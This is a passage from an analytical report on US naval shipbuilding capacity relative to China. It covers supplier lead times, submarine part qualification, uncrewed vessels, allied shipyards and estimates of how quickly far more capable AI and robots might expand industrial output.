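The factory has shown little output so far, and Everett's article does not mention any delivered parts. Power said in March 2026 that it would deliver its first materials within a year and reach full production within two. In September it began its first round of hiring, for senior managers and engineers, and aimed to have more than 100 employees by the end of the year. It is too early to call the project late, because first deliveries are not due until March 2027. But Hadrian does not expect to have 900 employees until the end of 2029, well after the March 2028 target for full production.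 Either the first phase needs far fewer people than the finished plant, or one of the dates will have to change.

Phelan praised Hadrian's Factory 4 as one system that could do what used to require dozens of suppliers. Parts could arrive faster because they would no longer travel between companies and wait at each one. But the Navy could also end up with another supplier that has no competitor. It would be safer if it kept ordering from some of the older companies until Hadrian had a record of deliveries.

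In October 2026 the technology company Anduril announced a similar project, a plant in Maryland for critical components of Virginia-class submarines. The company's own investment is $3.7 billion, according to Gomes and Tiwary (2026) in *Anduril, US Navy invest $6.6 billion to boost submarine parts production*. The Navy's contract is worth up to $2.9 billion, and payments depend on what the plant produces, according to Shephard Media's *Anduril’s $6.6bn wager on fixing America’s submarine bottleneck*. If the Navy sets the production targets well, it should learn much more from this contract than from many of the investments GAO examined.

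### Delays that faster machining can remove

In the valve example, machining and assembly take one of the 12 months, and waiting for a machine takes two. If a factory did the work instantly, with no queue, the valve would still take nine months.

Most of that saving would come from the queue, which can shrink a lot with only a little extra capacity. For a single machine whose jobs arrive at random and vary in length, a standard result is

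average wait = average time per job × u ÷ (1 − u),

where u is the share of the time that the machine is busy. If a job takes three days and the machine is busy 95% of the time, the average wait is 3 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 57 days. Making the machine 19% faster would leave it busy 80% of the time. Each job would then take about two and a half days, and the average wait would fall to 10 days.

Machines that stand idle for part of the week keep queues short, though they look wasteful to an accountant. This is a good argument for highly automated factories, because a company that relies on skilled machinists can't easily keep them waiting for orders. Power says Hadrian can leave spare machines and robots idle and use them for unexpected work without hiring or firing people.

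Before a supplier can machine a large cast part, a foundry has to make a mold, pour in molten steel and let it cool slowly so that it does not crack. The casting then needs heat treatment and inspection. AI could simulate how the metal will cool and change the mold to avoid holes, which would have prevented the late valve's second casting. The foundry would still need a furnace, a large enough pit and time for the steel to cool.

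Hadrian seems to have recognized this limit. In November 2026 it announced that it had bought Kutztown Foundry & Machine in Pennsylvania and would invest another $300 million there, according to The Vanguard USA's *Hadrian Buys Kutztown Foundry, Plans $300M Expansion* (2026). Power said only four or five small businesses could still do this work, and that all of them were bottlenecked. He had just bought one, so he had an interest in stressing how scarce they are. The Navy's submarine supplier office had found in August that "in many marketspaces, qualified industrial capacity already exists". If so, steadier orders and faster contracts could increase the supply of those parts more than new machines would.

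A 3D printer can build some metal parts layer by layer from powder or wire, so they don't need to be cast. Printing has cut lead times for some critical components by up to 70%, according to DVIDS's *Shattering Bottlenecks*. If it cut the five-month casting step by 70%, the valve would take eight and a half months. If machining were also instant, the valve would take five and a half months. Four of those months would go on contracts, tests, records, shipping and checks, which neither technology speeds up.

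### Why new parts still need tests

The Navy is strict about submarine parts because a single failure can sink the boat. It set up its submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, after the USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. The program covers the parts that keep water out and help a flooded submarine return to the surface. For the most critical parts, known as Level I, the supplier must also document what the metal is and where it came from.

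A company has to qualify once for each type of part, by showing that its process produces sound ones, and then inspect the parts it makes afterwards. Qualification can delay a new factory by many months, even if its machines are ready. The U.S. Navy estimates that Factory 4 will take 18–24 months to reach full production, including the time needed to qualify the components and meet SUBSAFE requirements. The Navy invested $30 million to qualify one company, PRL, to make a type of large steel casting for submarines.

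Printed parts go through the same process. In November 2026 Fairbanks Morse Defense shipped what it called the first 3D-printed part to meet both SUBSAFE and Level I requirements, an angled copper-nickel pipe fitting for a two-inch connection. MarineLink's *FMD Ships First-Ever 3D-Printed SUBSAFE Level 1 Component* reports that the qualification relied partly on an underwater explosion test of a second printed fitting. A computer can predict how a fitting will respond to an explosion, but the Navy needs tests like this to check the prediction.

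Some of the testing turned out to be unnecessary. In August 2026 the Navy issued rules intended to remove repeated engineering reviews, drawing changes and first-article tests when a supplier replaces a cast or forged part with a printed one. A first-article test checks the first part from a new process before the supplier makes more. The quality requirements for SUBSAFE and Level I parts still apply, according to ExecutiveGov's *Navy Advances 3D Printing for Submarines* (2026). The change suggests that certification times are not fixed, which supports people who expect AI to speed up manufacturing. The Navy may drop more tests as sensors record more about how each part was made, but probably one type of part at a time, because it needs a record of good parts before it can trust the data.

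AI can already save time on the paperwork by checking that the records for each piece of metal are complete and picking out the X-rays an inspector should look at first. In the valve example, halving the two months of tests, inspection and records would save one month, as much as making the machining and assembly instant.

### China's engine and component makers

China's merchant shipbuilding gives its suppliers far more regular work than American suppliers get. CSSC, the state group that builds most of the navy's ships, also owns WinGD, a Swiss company that designs large diesel engines for merchant ships. Chinese factories build these engines in large numbers. Merchant ships also need big castings for rudders and propellers, so both foundries and engine makers can stay busy between naval orders.

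Supplying merchant ships helps less with making naval gas turbines, and China depended for years on foreign designs for them. The turbines in its Type 052D and Type 055 destroyers derive from a Ukrainian model that Chinese companies learned to build themselves.

Reliance on foreign engines has also delayed Chinese submarine exports. In 2017, Thailand ordered a submarine from China designed to use German diesel engines, but Germany refused to allow their export for a Chinese-built military submarine. Although China had the docks, the workers and a design for the rest of the submarine, the project stalled until Thailand agreed in 2025 to accept a Chinese engine.

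## Uncrewed vessels, distributed shipbuilding and foreign yards

A navy can also gain strength without building large new docks. It can spread the work over more companies, buy vessels small enough for an ordinary boatyard, or order ships from allied countries that already have docks. The US Navy wants to do all three under the 30-year shipbuilding plan it published in May 2026. *U.S. Navy Unveils $65.8 Billion Shipbuilding Push to Launch Trump’s ‘Golden Fleet’* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the Navy's shipbuilding budget has doubled over two decades, but its fleet is no larger than in 2003.

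### How many vessels the Navy plans to buy

For fiscal years 2027 to 2031 the Navy wants 122 ships and 63 uncrewed vessels. Schuler gives these as separate totals, while Reisener (2026), in *Fy 2027 Shipbuilding Plan Provides Stark Assessment, but Questions Remain*, counts the 63 among the 122. The uncrewed vessels must be additional, because Reisener's count would leave only 59 ships with crews, and the Navy has requested 75 battle force ships for those years, according to Fabey in *Pentagon budget 2027*.

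The other 47 of the 122 cannot all be the 47 uncrewed surface vessels in the plan, because some are crewed auxiliary ships. Naval Today's *US Navy seeks $65.8 billion to build 34 ships, including next-gen battleships* (2026) reported that the Navy asked for 16 of these in 2027 alone. Subtracting those 16 and the battle force ships from the 122 leaves only 31, too few to include all 47 uncrewed vessels.

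The breakdown below combines Schuler's list with figures from Defense One's *Drone boats make debut in Navy’s 30-year shipbuilding plan* (2026) and the Navy's testimony to Congress, *Department of the Navy Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Potter, Austin and Behning, 2026).

| Type of vessel, fiscal years 2027–2031 | Number |
|---|---|
| Submarines | 15 |
| Aircraft carriers | 1 |
| Battleships | 3 |
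| Destroyers | 7 |
| Frigates | 4 |
| Large amphibious ships | 7 |
| Medium landing ships | 23 |
| Supply and support ships | 15 |
| All battle force ships | 75 |
| Other auxiliary ships | 47 |
| Medium uncrewed surface vessels | 47 |
| Extra-large uncrewed underwater vessels | 16 |
| Total | 185 |

The Navy also describes a fleet of 450 by 2031, made up of 299 battle force ships, 68 auxiliaries and 83 uncrewed vessels. Its shipbuilding plans had never combined these categories before, according to extracts in CDR Salamander's *We Have a Shipbuilding Plan*. The battle force would grow by only eight ships, from 291 today to 299, which is the figure comparable to China's more than 370 battle force ships.

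### Spreading the work over more sites

In distributed shipbuilding, smaller companies make sections of a ship and send them to a main yard for assembly. About 10% of the work on Navy ships now takes place at distributed sites, and the Navy's goal is 50%. Austal in Alabama, for example, builds small sections of submarines, installs the equipment inside them and sends them by barge to Electric Boat, according to Labs. More than 20 companies do outside work for the two submarine builders.

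The main yards' share of the work would fall from 90% to 50%. If each ship takes as much work as before, their current workforce could handle 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 times as many ships. Other sites can also hire people in towns where no shipyard competes for welders. But these sites can't take over final assembly or sea trials, so a yard that lacks building positions or test engineers would gain less.

The sections also have to arrive complete. Suppose a section requires 10,000 hours of workshop labor and the supplier delivers it with 2,000 hours unfinished. If the main yard can do the remaining work only after joining the section to the ship, that work takes about eight times as long under the 1-3-8 rule, or 16,000 hours, which is more than the yard would have spent building the whole section in its own workshop.

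AI could help prevent this. Laser scanners can measure a finished section, and software can compare it with the neighboring one, perhaps hundreds of miles away, to show where workers should trim the steel before shipping. Planning software can also warn the main yard that a section will be late. A finished design becomes even more important, though, because every change has to reach all the companies involved.

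Distributed work has not yet increased attack submarine production. The yards averaged only 1.1 a year even with more than 20 companies helping, and Labs says it remains to be seen whether outsourcing will raise that rate. Some of the companies may still be learning, since any yard new to naval work has to make the mistakes that experienced yards made long ago.

New yards can start more easily with simpler ships. Bollinger will build the first of the medium landing ships, which carry Marines and their supplies onto beaches. Fincantieri's Wisconsin yard will build the next four, and a construction manager will hold a competition for the rest, according to Potter and colleagues. These 23 ships make up almost a third of the battle force ships in the five-year plan, and none of them has to be built in a submarine or destroyer yard.

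### What the uncrewed vessels are

The Navy's main type of uncrewed vessel is the medium unmanned surface vessel, or MUSV. The first two, Sea Hunter and Seahawk, are each about 41 meters long and weigh 142 tonnes fully loaded, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy Plans 47 MUSV Drone Ships Through 2031 for Indo-Pacific*. A destroyer weighs more than 50 times as much. Yards that build tugs, ferries or fishing boats could build a vessel this small.

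The Navy expects to pay $3.11 billion for 47 of them, or about $66 million each. In 2020 it gave L3 Technologies a $35 million contract for one prototype, with options for eight more that would have brought the total to $281 million, or about $31 million each. The price per vessel has more than doubled, partly because of inflation, though the new vessels may also be larger or better equipped. The underwater vessels cost about the same per vessel, at $1.1 billion for 16.

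Yards still have to build almost all of this fleet. The Navy's experience comes from prototypes, including the first two, Mariner and Ranger, though it has also received hundreds of much smaller drone boats. Production could start quickly. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Defense One that several companies have mature designs or vessels under construction. He said the Navy had asked whether a contractor could build five or ten in fiscal year 2027.

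To encourage smaller yards, the Navy will hold repeated competitions for uncrewed vessels and buy existing designs where it can. Defense Daily's *Navy Reveals Long-Term MUSV Fleet Size* reports that the Navy sees these purchases as a way to revive the shipbuilding industry. The Navy will also pay for the vessels from a general equipment account instead of the shipbuilding budget, which may let it change designs more often.

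Its delivery schedule looks too optimistic. The Navy had money for 36 vessels in 2026 and expects to have 39 in 2027 and 83 in 2031. Those figures equal the running total of purchases, which leaves no time for construction. The Navy would have 71 vessels in 2031 if each took a year to build, and 59 if each took two years.

### AI as the crew

On an uncrewed vessel, software does the work of the officers on watch. It combines radar, camera and position signals into a list of nearby ships, predicts where each one is heading, and chooses a course that follows the international rules for avoiding collisions. Other programs monitor engine temperature, pressure and vibration, and can reduce speed or switch to a spare pump if something goes wrong.

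An uncrewed vessel also takes less work to build. It needs no cabins, galley or mess, and much less plumbing and ventilation. Outfitting is a large share of the labor on a warship, so AI that can replace a crew may save more shipyard hours than AI that improves the design of crew quarters.

Repairs are harder to automate than steering. Sailors on a crewed ship change filters, tighten leaking joints and replace failed parts at sea. Sea Hunter sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back without a crew in a test that ended in early 2019, but people from an escort vessel boarded it briefly to check its electrical and propulsion systems. An uncrewed vessel on a wartime patrol would need enough spare machinery to keep going until it reached a port.

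Reliability strongly affects how many vessels the Navy can keep in place:

share of time on patrol = (days at sea − days spent traveling) ÷ (days at sea + days in port).

Guam is about 1,500 nautical miles from Taiwan, or a little over five days away at 12 knots. If a vessel can run for 30 days and then needs 15 days in port, it spends about 20 of every 45 days on patrol, or 44%, after the trip out and back. A fleet of 83 could therefore keep 36 on patrol. If the machinery lasted only 15 days between repairs, the share would fall to 15%, and the same fleet could keep only about 13 on patrol, almost two-thirds fewer.

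Fighting demands more of the software. A vessel that carries missiles needs accurate data on its targets, a radio link that an enemy cannot easily jam, and rules for when it may fire. If it loses contact, it can either wait for permission and perhaps miss its chance, or attack without a human decision. Hunting submarines is harder still, because it requires quiet machinery, good knowledge of local water conditions, and help from aircraft and other ships.

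The Navy wants to put weapons and sensors in containers that crews could swap between uncrewed vessels, frigates and other ships. It has not yet chosen particular weapons or sensors for the uncrewed vessels. One might carry missiles while another carried sonar or relayed messages. To be swapped quickly, the containers need common connections for power, cooling and data. Otherwise, engineers would have to fit each container to each vessel before it sailed.

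Uncrewed vessels also require spending on weapons, testing, training and maintenance, on top of the cost of the hull. At an April hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), a senator asked the Navy how much it planned to spend on these. Clark calculates that the plan would enlarge the whole fleet by about 100 vessels, or a third, while upkeep budgets would rise only with inflation. He expects later Navy leaders to retire or lay up ships to save money.

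The Navy could get more missiles to sea even faster by using existing hulls. The Congressional Budget Office's *Increasing the Size and Missile Capability of the Navy's Fleet* (2026) examines three options for 2030: adding launchers to existing and reactivated warships, to used merchant ships, or to used uncrewed vessels. Another shipyard has already built a used merchant ship, but the Navy would still have to install the launchers, and the ship would be easier to sink than a warship.

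### Smaller frigates and much larger battleships

The Navy's choice of crewed ships could matter more to the yards than all its uncrewed vessels. In August, after the Navy had published its plan, CBO lowered its estimate of how much construction the smaller FF(X) frigate would save over 30 years. According to WorkBoat, the estimate fell from 264,000 tons in April to 227,000 tons, or 45% of the frigate tonnage.

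The new battleship more than cancels that saving. CBO estimates that each one would weigh 28,000 tons without crew, fuel or stores, so 15 would weigh 420,000 tons, more than the 28 future destroyers they were supposed to replace. The Navy now also plans to keep building its current destroyers, at two a year from 2030, according to Defence Industry Europe.

Overall, the yards would have to build 60% more tonnage of large surface warships than under the 2025 plan, according to *The Navy's New Battleship Program* (2026) by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). By 2035 the tonnage would more than double. A yard with the same number of workers would have to cut its labor per ton by 37.5% to build 60% more. CBO says AI, automation and modular construction could make the battleship cheaper per ton than earlier ships, but it doesn't predict by how much.

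Bath and Ingalls both said they could build a 35,000-ton battleship, but the Navy has since decided to make it nuclear-powered. Neither yard is certified for nuclear construction, so the Navy wants Newport News to assemble the ship. Newport News is already behind schedule on three carriers and many submarines, and CBO warns that the battleship could delay them further. Bath and Ingalls also have a backlog. A destroyer takes about 11 years, according to WorkBoat's account of CBO's August report, two years longer than the figure Labs gave in April.

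The Navy plans to order the first battleship in 2028. Clark says a ship like this normally takes five years to design and seven or more to build, so even a start in late 2025 would leave less than half the usual design time before the order. AI might speed up the design enough to finish it in time. If it did not, the Navy would risk repeating its mistake with the Constellation, which it began building before the drawings were ready.

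The battleships would average about $18 billion each, and the first would cost $23 billion. If the design grew to 41,000 tons, as the Navy's budget documents allow, the first ship would cost 16% more, according to Breaking Defense. For the average price, the Navy could buy six destroyers or about 270 medium uncrewed vessels. The Maritime Executive's *CBO* compares the battleship's 128 launch cells with 480 on six destroyers. The destroyer figure is low, because the current version has 96 cells, or 576 on six ships.

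The Navy argues that a battleship, unlike a destroyer, would have space and power for lasers, a railgun and large hypersonic missiles, and could serve as a command post. Reisener questions how putting so much into one ship fits with the Navy's aim of spreading its weapons over many. The battleship also needs the shipyard with the least spare capacity, whereas the plan's frigates and uncrewed vessels bring in yards that have room for more work.

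### Ships from allied yards

South Korea and Japan have the docks and workers that the United States lacks. Japan's yards alone completed almost a quarter as much compensated gross tonnage as China's in 2025. Either country could deliver a tanker within a few years without AI, but US law is the main obstacle to the Navy using their yards.

Title 10, section 8679 of the US Code bars foreign yards from building vessels for the American armed forces, or major parts of their hulls and superstructures. The president can waive this ban in the interest of national security. After long delays to its heavy icebreaker, the Coast Guard ordered the first two of a medium type from a yard in Finland, where companies build about 60% of the world's icebreakers.

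The Navy wants to start with simple ships. It plans to buy five tankers by 2031 for about $460 million each, "potentially from overseas shipyards initially", according to Potter and colleagues. Uncrowned Armory reports that the Navy also asked Congress to let allied yards make selected parts of combat ships. The Navy said this would supplement American yards when they cannot meet its schedule.

In June 2026, however, the Senate Armed Services Committee drafted an annual defense bill that would remove the president's waiver, according to *Congress seeks to limit US Navy vessels built in foreign shipyards* (Barrett, 2026). Allied yards could then build only fuel tankers and roll-on/roll-off ships, which carry vehicles, and no more than two ships of each class. At most two of the Navy's five tankers could come from abroad, and the draft has no similar exception for combat ships. The restrictions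 would take effect only if they became law.

Ordering support ships abroad would also do little to relieve the yards that build submarines and destroyers. Support ships make up over a third of naval tonnage under construction, but most of that tonnage is at other yards. Moving the work to South Korea would free welders and docks at NASSCO in San Diego, which builds oilers, but not at Electric Boat, which builds submarines. It could leave NASSCO without enough orders to keep its workforce.

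Labs shows how a steady flow of orders could help such a yard. Under the 2025 plan, the Navy would have bought one oiler a year from 2029 to 2033 and two a year from 2034 to 2036, followed by five years without an order for a large supply ship. Buying one a year until 2039 would provide the same 11 oilers, and ordering the next class two years early, in 2040, would then eliminate the gap without a new dock or AI.

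The law restricts a yard's location but not its ownership, so foreign companies can avoid the ban by building in the United States. The Australian company Austal and Italy's Fincantieri already own two of the eight main naval yards. The South Korean group Hanwha bought a merchant yard in Philadelphia in 2024, and HD Hyundai plans a new one on the Gulf Coast with Kiewit. In 2025 South Korea also pledged $150 billion for American shipbuilding as part of a trade deal.

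*Carriers, shipbuilding, and foreign ownership in new US naval plan* (Thomas, 2026) reports that President Trump announced measures in August 2026 to revive naval shipbuilding, including foreign ownership of sites. A foreign owner can bring money, better production methods and experienced managers. But it still has to hire American welders and wait for American suppliers, so it will not immediately match the speed of its yards at home.

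Docks in South Korea and Japan would help most before a war. Both countries are within range of Chinese missiles, and their governments might not want to build or repair American warships during a conflict they had stayed out of. Ships the Navy had already received would not depend on that decision.

### Whether many small vessels make the tonnage gap matter less

Supporters of uncrewed vessels argue that a navy needs fewer large ships if it spreads its missiles and sensors over many cheap hulls. Building these vessels would take little shipyard capacity. At the size of the prototypes, all 83 vessels planned for 2031 would together weigh about 12,000 tonnes, less than two destroyers.

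The uncrewed vessels could still carry a useful number of missiles. If each held eight, split between two containers, the 83 vessels would carry 664, about as many as seven destroyers. The vessels would cost about $5.5 billion and the destroyers about $21 billion, not counting the missiles. The 142-tonne prototypes are probably too small for such a load, so armed vessels might have to be larger and more expensive. They would also lack a destroyer's radar and would have to get their target data from other ships or aircraft.

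China can build small vessels too. It has hundreds of shipyards and large electronics and engine industries, and it displayed extra-large uncrewed submarines at a military parade in Beijing in September 2025. Its vessels would also have much shorter distances to cover. With the same 30 days at sea and 15 in port, a vessel based 100 nautical miles from its patrol area would spend 65% of its time on patrol, compared with 44% for one based in Guam. China could therefore keep the same number on patrol with a third fewer vessels.

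Even in equal numbers, drone boats and missiles would not necessarily help both sides equally. They are most useful against large ships, so they favor the side trying to stop the other from crossing the sea. Ukraine used explosive drone boats to push much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from its coast, although it had almost no large warships. To invade Taiwan, China would have to send many big ships across the strait, which drones could not replace. American carriers and supply ships would face the same threat farther out.

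Small vessels therefore reduce the importance of the tonnage gap most in a short war to stop an invasion. In a longer war, both countries would have to replace and repair large ships, so China's docks would matter again. Even if a boatyard can finish a hull every month, the United States would also need other factories to make enough missiles to refill the containers.

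## How fast far more capable AI could build new shipyards

Planning software and welding robots would help existing shipyards. Some researchers expect much more from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. If AGI could also run robots that could build more robots and factories, physical output would no longer depend on the number of workers. The hypothesis that output would then grow ever faster is called the industrial explosion. If it is right, China's lead in docks and shipbuilders might last only a few years.

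### Three stages of an industrial explosion

The best-known account is *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) by Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. Forethought calls the paper a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. A welder might wear a phone with a camera and microphone while AI watches the job and gives advice. AI could also coordinate thousands of people and change the plan whenever something ran late. Forethought estimates the gain as

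2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or about tenfold.

The first number comes from studies in which the best workers in a firm produced 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The second comes from a similar comparison between firms. The third is based on the assumption that people who lose office jobs to AI move into manual work.

American shipyards could probably get part of this gain, since they built destroyers almost twice as fast in the 2000s. But the multiplication covers only labor. Ten times as many warships would also need ten times as many reduction gears, castings and radars, and much more room to assemble them.

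In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. Factories would together make the parts, the machines that make the parts, and the finished robots, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Forethought estimates that the number of robots could at first double in about a year.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build larger things. Small machines can work faster, and Forethought uses animals to guess how much faster. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought suggests days or weeks as the shortest doubling time for machines. These examples show that complicated things can multiply quickly, but they don't help estimate how long it would take to make a submarine's gears.

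### Where the one-year doubling time comes from

The first of Forethought's two methods for estimating robot growth compares factories' annual output with the value of their buildings and equipment. In 2022 American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note prints "bn" for both figures, but the ratio is the same.) If all that output were new factories and machines, the stock would double in 5.4 ÷ 2.6 = 2.1 years. Forethought thinks very capable AI managers could cut that by a factor of two to four. After allowing for construction time and labor costs, it estimates a doubling time of a year or less.

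The other method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and as well as the best people, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories, and building them quickly, would add to the cost and raise the estimate to one or two years. Savings on human office work lower it to about one year.

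These numbers are rough, and the note's appendix ends with a longer estimate, "on the order of a few years". The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two years, so a two-year doubling has a precedent, but a one-year doubling would be new for a product of this kind.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses more detailed data: US government tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Steelmaking needs ore and electricity, machinery needs steel, and a new factory needs concrete, steel and machinery. From these tables, he calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if robots did the work and companies reinvested everything they made. The robots are a small part of the cost. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off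 an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks.

His results depend on how hard the factories run and how much people consume.

| Assumptions | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Today's methods, factories at emergency levels of use, with construction delays | 1.2 years |
| The same, with every factory running 168 hours a week | 9 months |
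| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants instead of fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Production methods changed to suit robots | 4–8 months |

The first two rows come from Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, and the last from *Part 3*. All of them describe an economy already geared to making machines that make more machines. Today's American economy makes too many consumer goods and services to fit that description. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double for the first time, with electricity doubling in about four years and again in another two.

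Even on the fast view, a one-year doubling time does not start on the day AGI arrives, because it also assumes that engineers have worked out how to replace human labor with machines. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5*, Binder asks whether people with AGI would know which robots to build.

### Why intelligence may not be enough

In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, US Navy engineering officer Sean Lavelle expects AGI to produce ideas and designs very quickly but argues that physical limits will remain. He says skilled human thinking is now the scarcest input at every step from a battlefield observation to mass production. Once AGI makes such thinking abundant, he expects shortages of factories, laboratories, test ranges and reports from the field.

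Early versions of the P-51 Mustang, an American fighter of World War II, had poor range and performed badly at altitude. Pilots reported the problems, engineers fitted a different engine, and the aircraft became a great success. A navy gets this kind of feedback slowly, because a new class of ship may take ten years to reach the sea.

Lavelle and Binder disagree most about robots. Lavelle says general-purpose robots are still clumsy at many of the jobs needed to build military equipment. Binder replies, in effect, that they are clumsy because of how they are controlled, not because of their arms. Industrial robots have been stronger and more precise than people for over 50 years, and operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s. He argues that if AI can do every job a person can do at a computer, it can also learn to operate those arms.

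Binder seems more likely to be right about this in the long run, since AI that can replace a mechanical engineer should be able to learn to weld. But his tables can't be used to answer Lavelle's point about testing, because he assumes that companies keep making products they already understand. Lavelle's objection is therefore weaker for building another 50 Arleigh Burke destroyers than for building a new type of submarine.

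Other researchers doubt the idea, or at least the confidence behind it. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, defines explosive growth as world output rising 30% above its previous peak in a year, which means doubling in about 2.6 years. It concludes that high confidence in such growth is unwarranted, partly because the predictions apply economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has seen them work. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* calls an AI economy that can maintain and expand itself "a pretty late milestone". The economists Trammell and Korinek, by contrast, conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth. Automating research alone might not, so a country with brilliant AI scientists but few robots could still take a long time to build new docks.

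Some of this disagreement comes from arguing about the whole economy at once. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) suggests it is more useful to choose one technology, state what the AI can do, and estimate how long that AI would need to build it. Epoch AI accepts that nobody can predict the methods of a system much smarter than people. But if many AIs as capable as human experts could do the job in three years, smarter ones could presumably do it at least as fast. Epoch AI calls the comparison with fruit flies weak evidence on its own.

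### Building one new destroyer yard

A destroyer yard is a good example because the product is familiar and the steps are known. The right-hand column below is a rough estimate that assumes AI can match the best human engineers and managers and can run robots as capable as skilled tradespeople, and that the government gives it money and a deep-water site. The ship times in the middle column are those of the destroyer Ted Stevens.

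| Step | Recent experience | With far more capable AI and robots |
|---|---|---|
| Yard with a ship lift and building positions on land, including planning | 2–4 years | 1–2 years |
| First steel to launch | 3.3 years | 1–1.5 years |
| Launch to delivery | 2.4 years | 0.5–1 year |
| Total | About 8–10 years | 2.5–4.5 years |

Contractors finished Tesla's car factory in Shanghai in 168 days, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*. A shipyard also needs a quay, dredged water in front of it, and foundations that can carry a destroyer, so building one in one to two years is already fast.

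Binder assumes that a ship's hull takes 12 months to build and ignores the years an order may wait before work starts. Twelve months is realistic for a tanker from a good Korean yard but optimistic for a destroyer. The destroyer Ted Stevens took 3.3 years to reach launch. Robots working three shifts could save much of that time, but they would have to share the same narrow compartments.

Cheap robot labor would also change the best design for a shipyard. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* argues that older factory designs, which used more workers and less machinery, could become the better choice. A steel mill from 1947 used less equipment per ton than a modern one. In shipbuilding, that might mean going back to plain slipways like those of World War II, with large crews of robots finishing the ship afterwards. Under the 1-3-8 rule, the same work would still take more hours on the ship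 than in a workshop, but a yard with plenty of robots could accept that. The yard could also be built to last for less time. Pearl Harbor's new dock was designed to last 150 years, which is excessive if output doubles every year or two.

Making a ship's parts could take longer than building the shipyard. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, Binder estimates how long each industry would need to produce enough to replace its own equipment, counting everything it buys from other industries. With factories running at emergency levels, iron and steel would need about 18 days and machine tools about 29, so steel plate should not hold up a shipyard for long. Binder is less sure about complex machinery such as vehicles, robots and chips, which need longer supply chains. A destroyer's turbines and radar belong in that group.

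A few jobs might still need people, such as approving welds on a submarine. By Amdahl's law, those jobs would limit how quickly one ship could be finished, but Binder points out that they would limit total output much less. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before shipyards had to hire more people. Inspectors take time to train, though, so a former pipefitter could not start approving reactor welds immediately.

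### How long it would take to catch up

Let R be China's capacity divided by America's. If American capacity doubles every d years and China's every c years, the two are equal after

years to parity = log₂(R) ÷ (1/d − 1/c).

The formula divides the number of doublings America needs by the number it gains on China each year. If China does not grow, 1/c is zero and the formula becomes log₂(R) × d. For R = 232, America needs 7.9 doublings, because 2 to the power of 7.9 is about 232.

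The ratio of 232 compares merchant shipbuilding. For warships, the ratio was roughly 1.2 to 2.1 by tonnage in 2025. A ratio of 3 is a cautious assumption, and is about the ratio of Chinese to American warships launched after 2010.

| US doubling time | China's doubling time | R = 232 | R = 3 | R = 2.1 | R = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | No growth | 7.9 years | 1.6 years | 1.1 years | 0.3 years |
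| 2.8 years | No growth | 22 years | 4.5 years | 3.0 years | 0.7 years |
| 5 years | No growth | 39 years | 7.9 years | 5.4 years | 1.3 years |
| 1 year | 2 years | 15.7 years | 3.2 years | 2.1 years | 0.5 years |
| 2 years | 3 years | 47 years | 9.5 years | 6.4 years | 1.6 years |
| Same as China's | Same as America's | Never | Never | Never | Never |

History gives some idea of which doubling times are realistic. In the greatest shipbuilding boom of recent times, China's yearly output of merchant ships rose from 1 million gross tons in 1996 to 39 million in 2011, doubling every 2.8 years without AI. American naval tonnage under construction rose by 80% between 2014 and 2024, a rate at which it would double in about 12 years. Even a five-year doubling time would be a big change for the United States. A one-year doubling time would be almost three times as fast as China's.

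The size of the starting gap matters as much as the speed of growth. If output doubles every year, closing a 232-fold gap takes almost eight years, while closing the warship gap takes about one at most. Situational Awareness' *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, an older statement of the fast view, suggests growth in the tens of percent a year and says the leading economies would "trounce" the others within a decade. At 30% a year, output would grow about 14-fold in ten years, which would be more than enough to pass China in warships but far too little to do so in tankers.

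All these times start when new capacity begins to deliver ships, so the wait for the first yard must be added. With a wait of 2.5 to 4.5 years, a one-year doubling time and R = 2.1, parity would come roughly four to six years after the decision to build, if China's capacity didn't grow. Existing yards could close much of the warship gap sooner if they again took only five years to build a destroyer.

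If China keeps growing during the wait, the gap widens before the first American yard opens. If the wait is three years and China's capacity doubles every two, a ratio of 2.1 would become 5.9. Even if American capacity then doubled every year, catching up would take another 5.1 years, or about eight in total. Adding the three-year wait to the 2.1 years in the table would give only about five.

Smooth doubling is a simplification too, because docks do not build docks. A country with enough cranes and concrete could start ten of them in the same month, get nothing for several years, and then get all ten at once. Binder's series includes a formula for the effect of such delays:

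growth rate = a × e^(−growth rate × delay),

where a is the growth rate without any delay. If a is 0.8 a year, output doubles in about 10 months. A one-year delay on all new equipment raises that to 17 months, and a four-year delay raises it to 2.6 years. An economy that needed new docks before it could grow would therefore grow much more slowly than one that only needed new robots.

### What happens if both countries have the AI

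If Chinese and American warship capacity grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same but the absolute gap widens. For example, if China starts with 2.1 units of capacity to America's one and both double three times, China will have 16.8 units and America eight, and China's lead will have grown from 1.1 units to 8.8.

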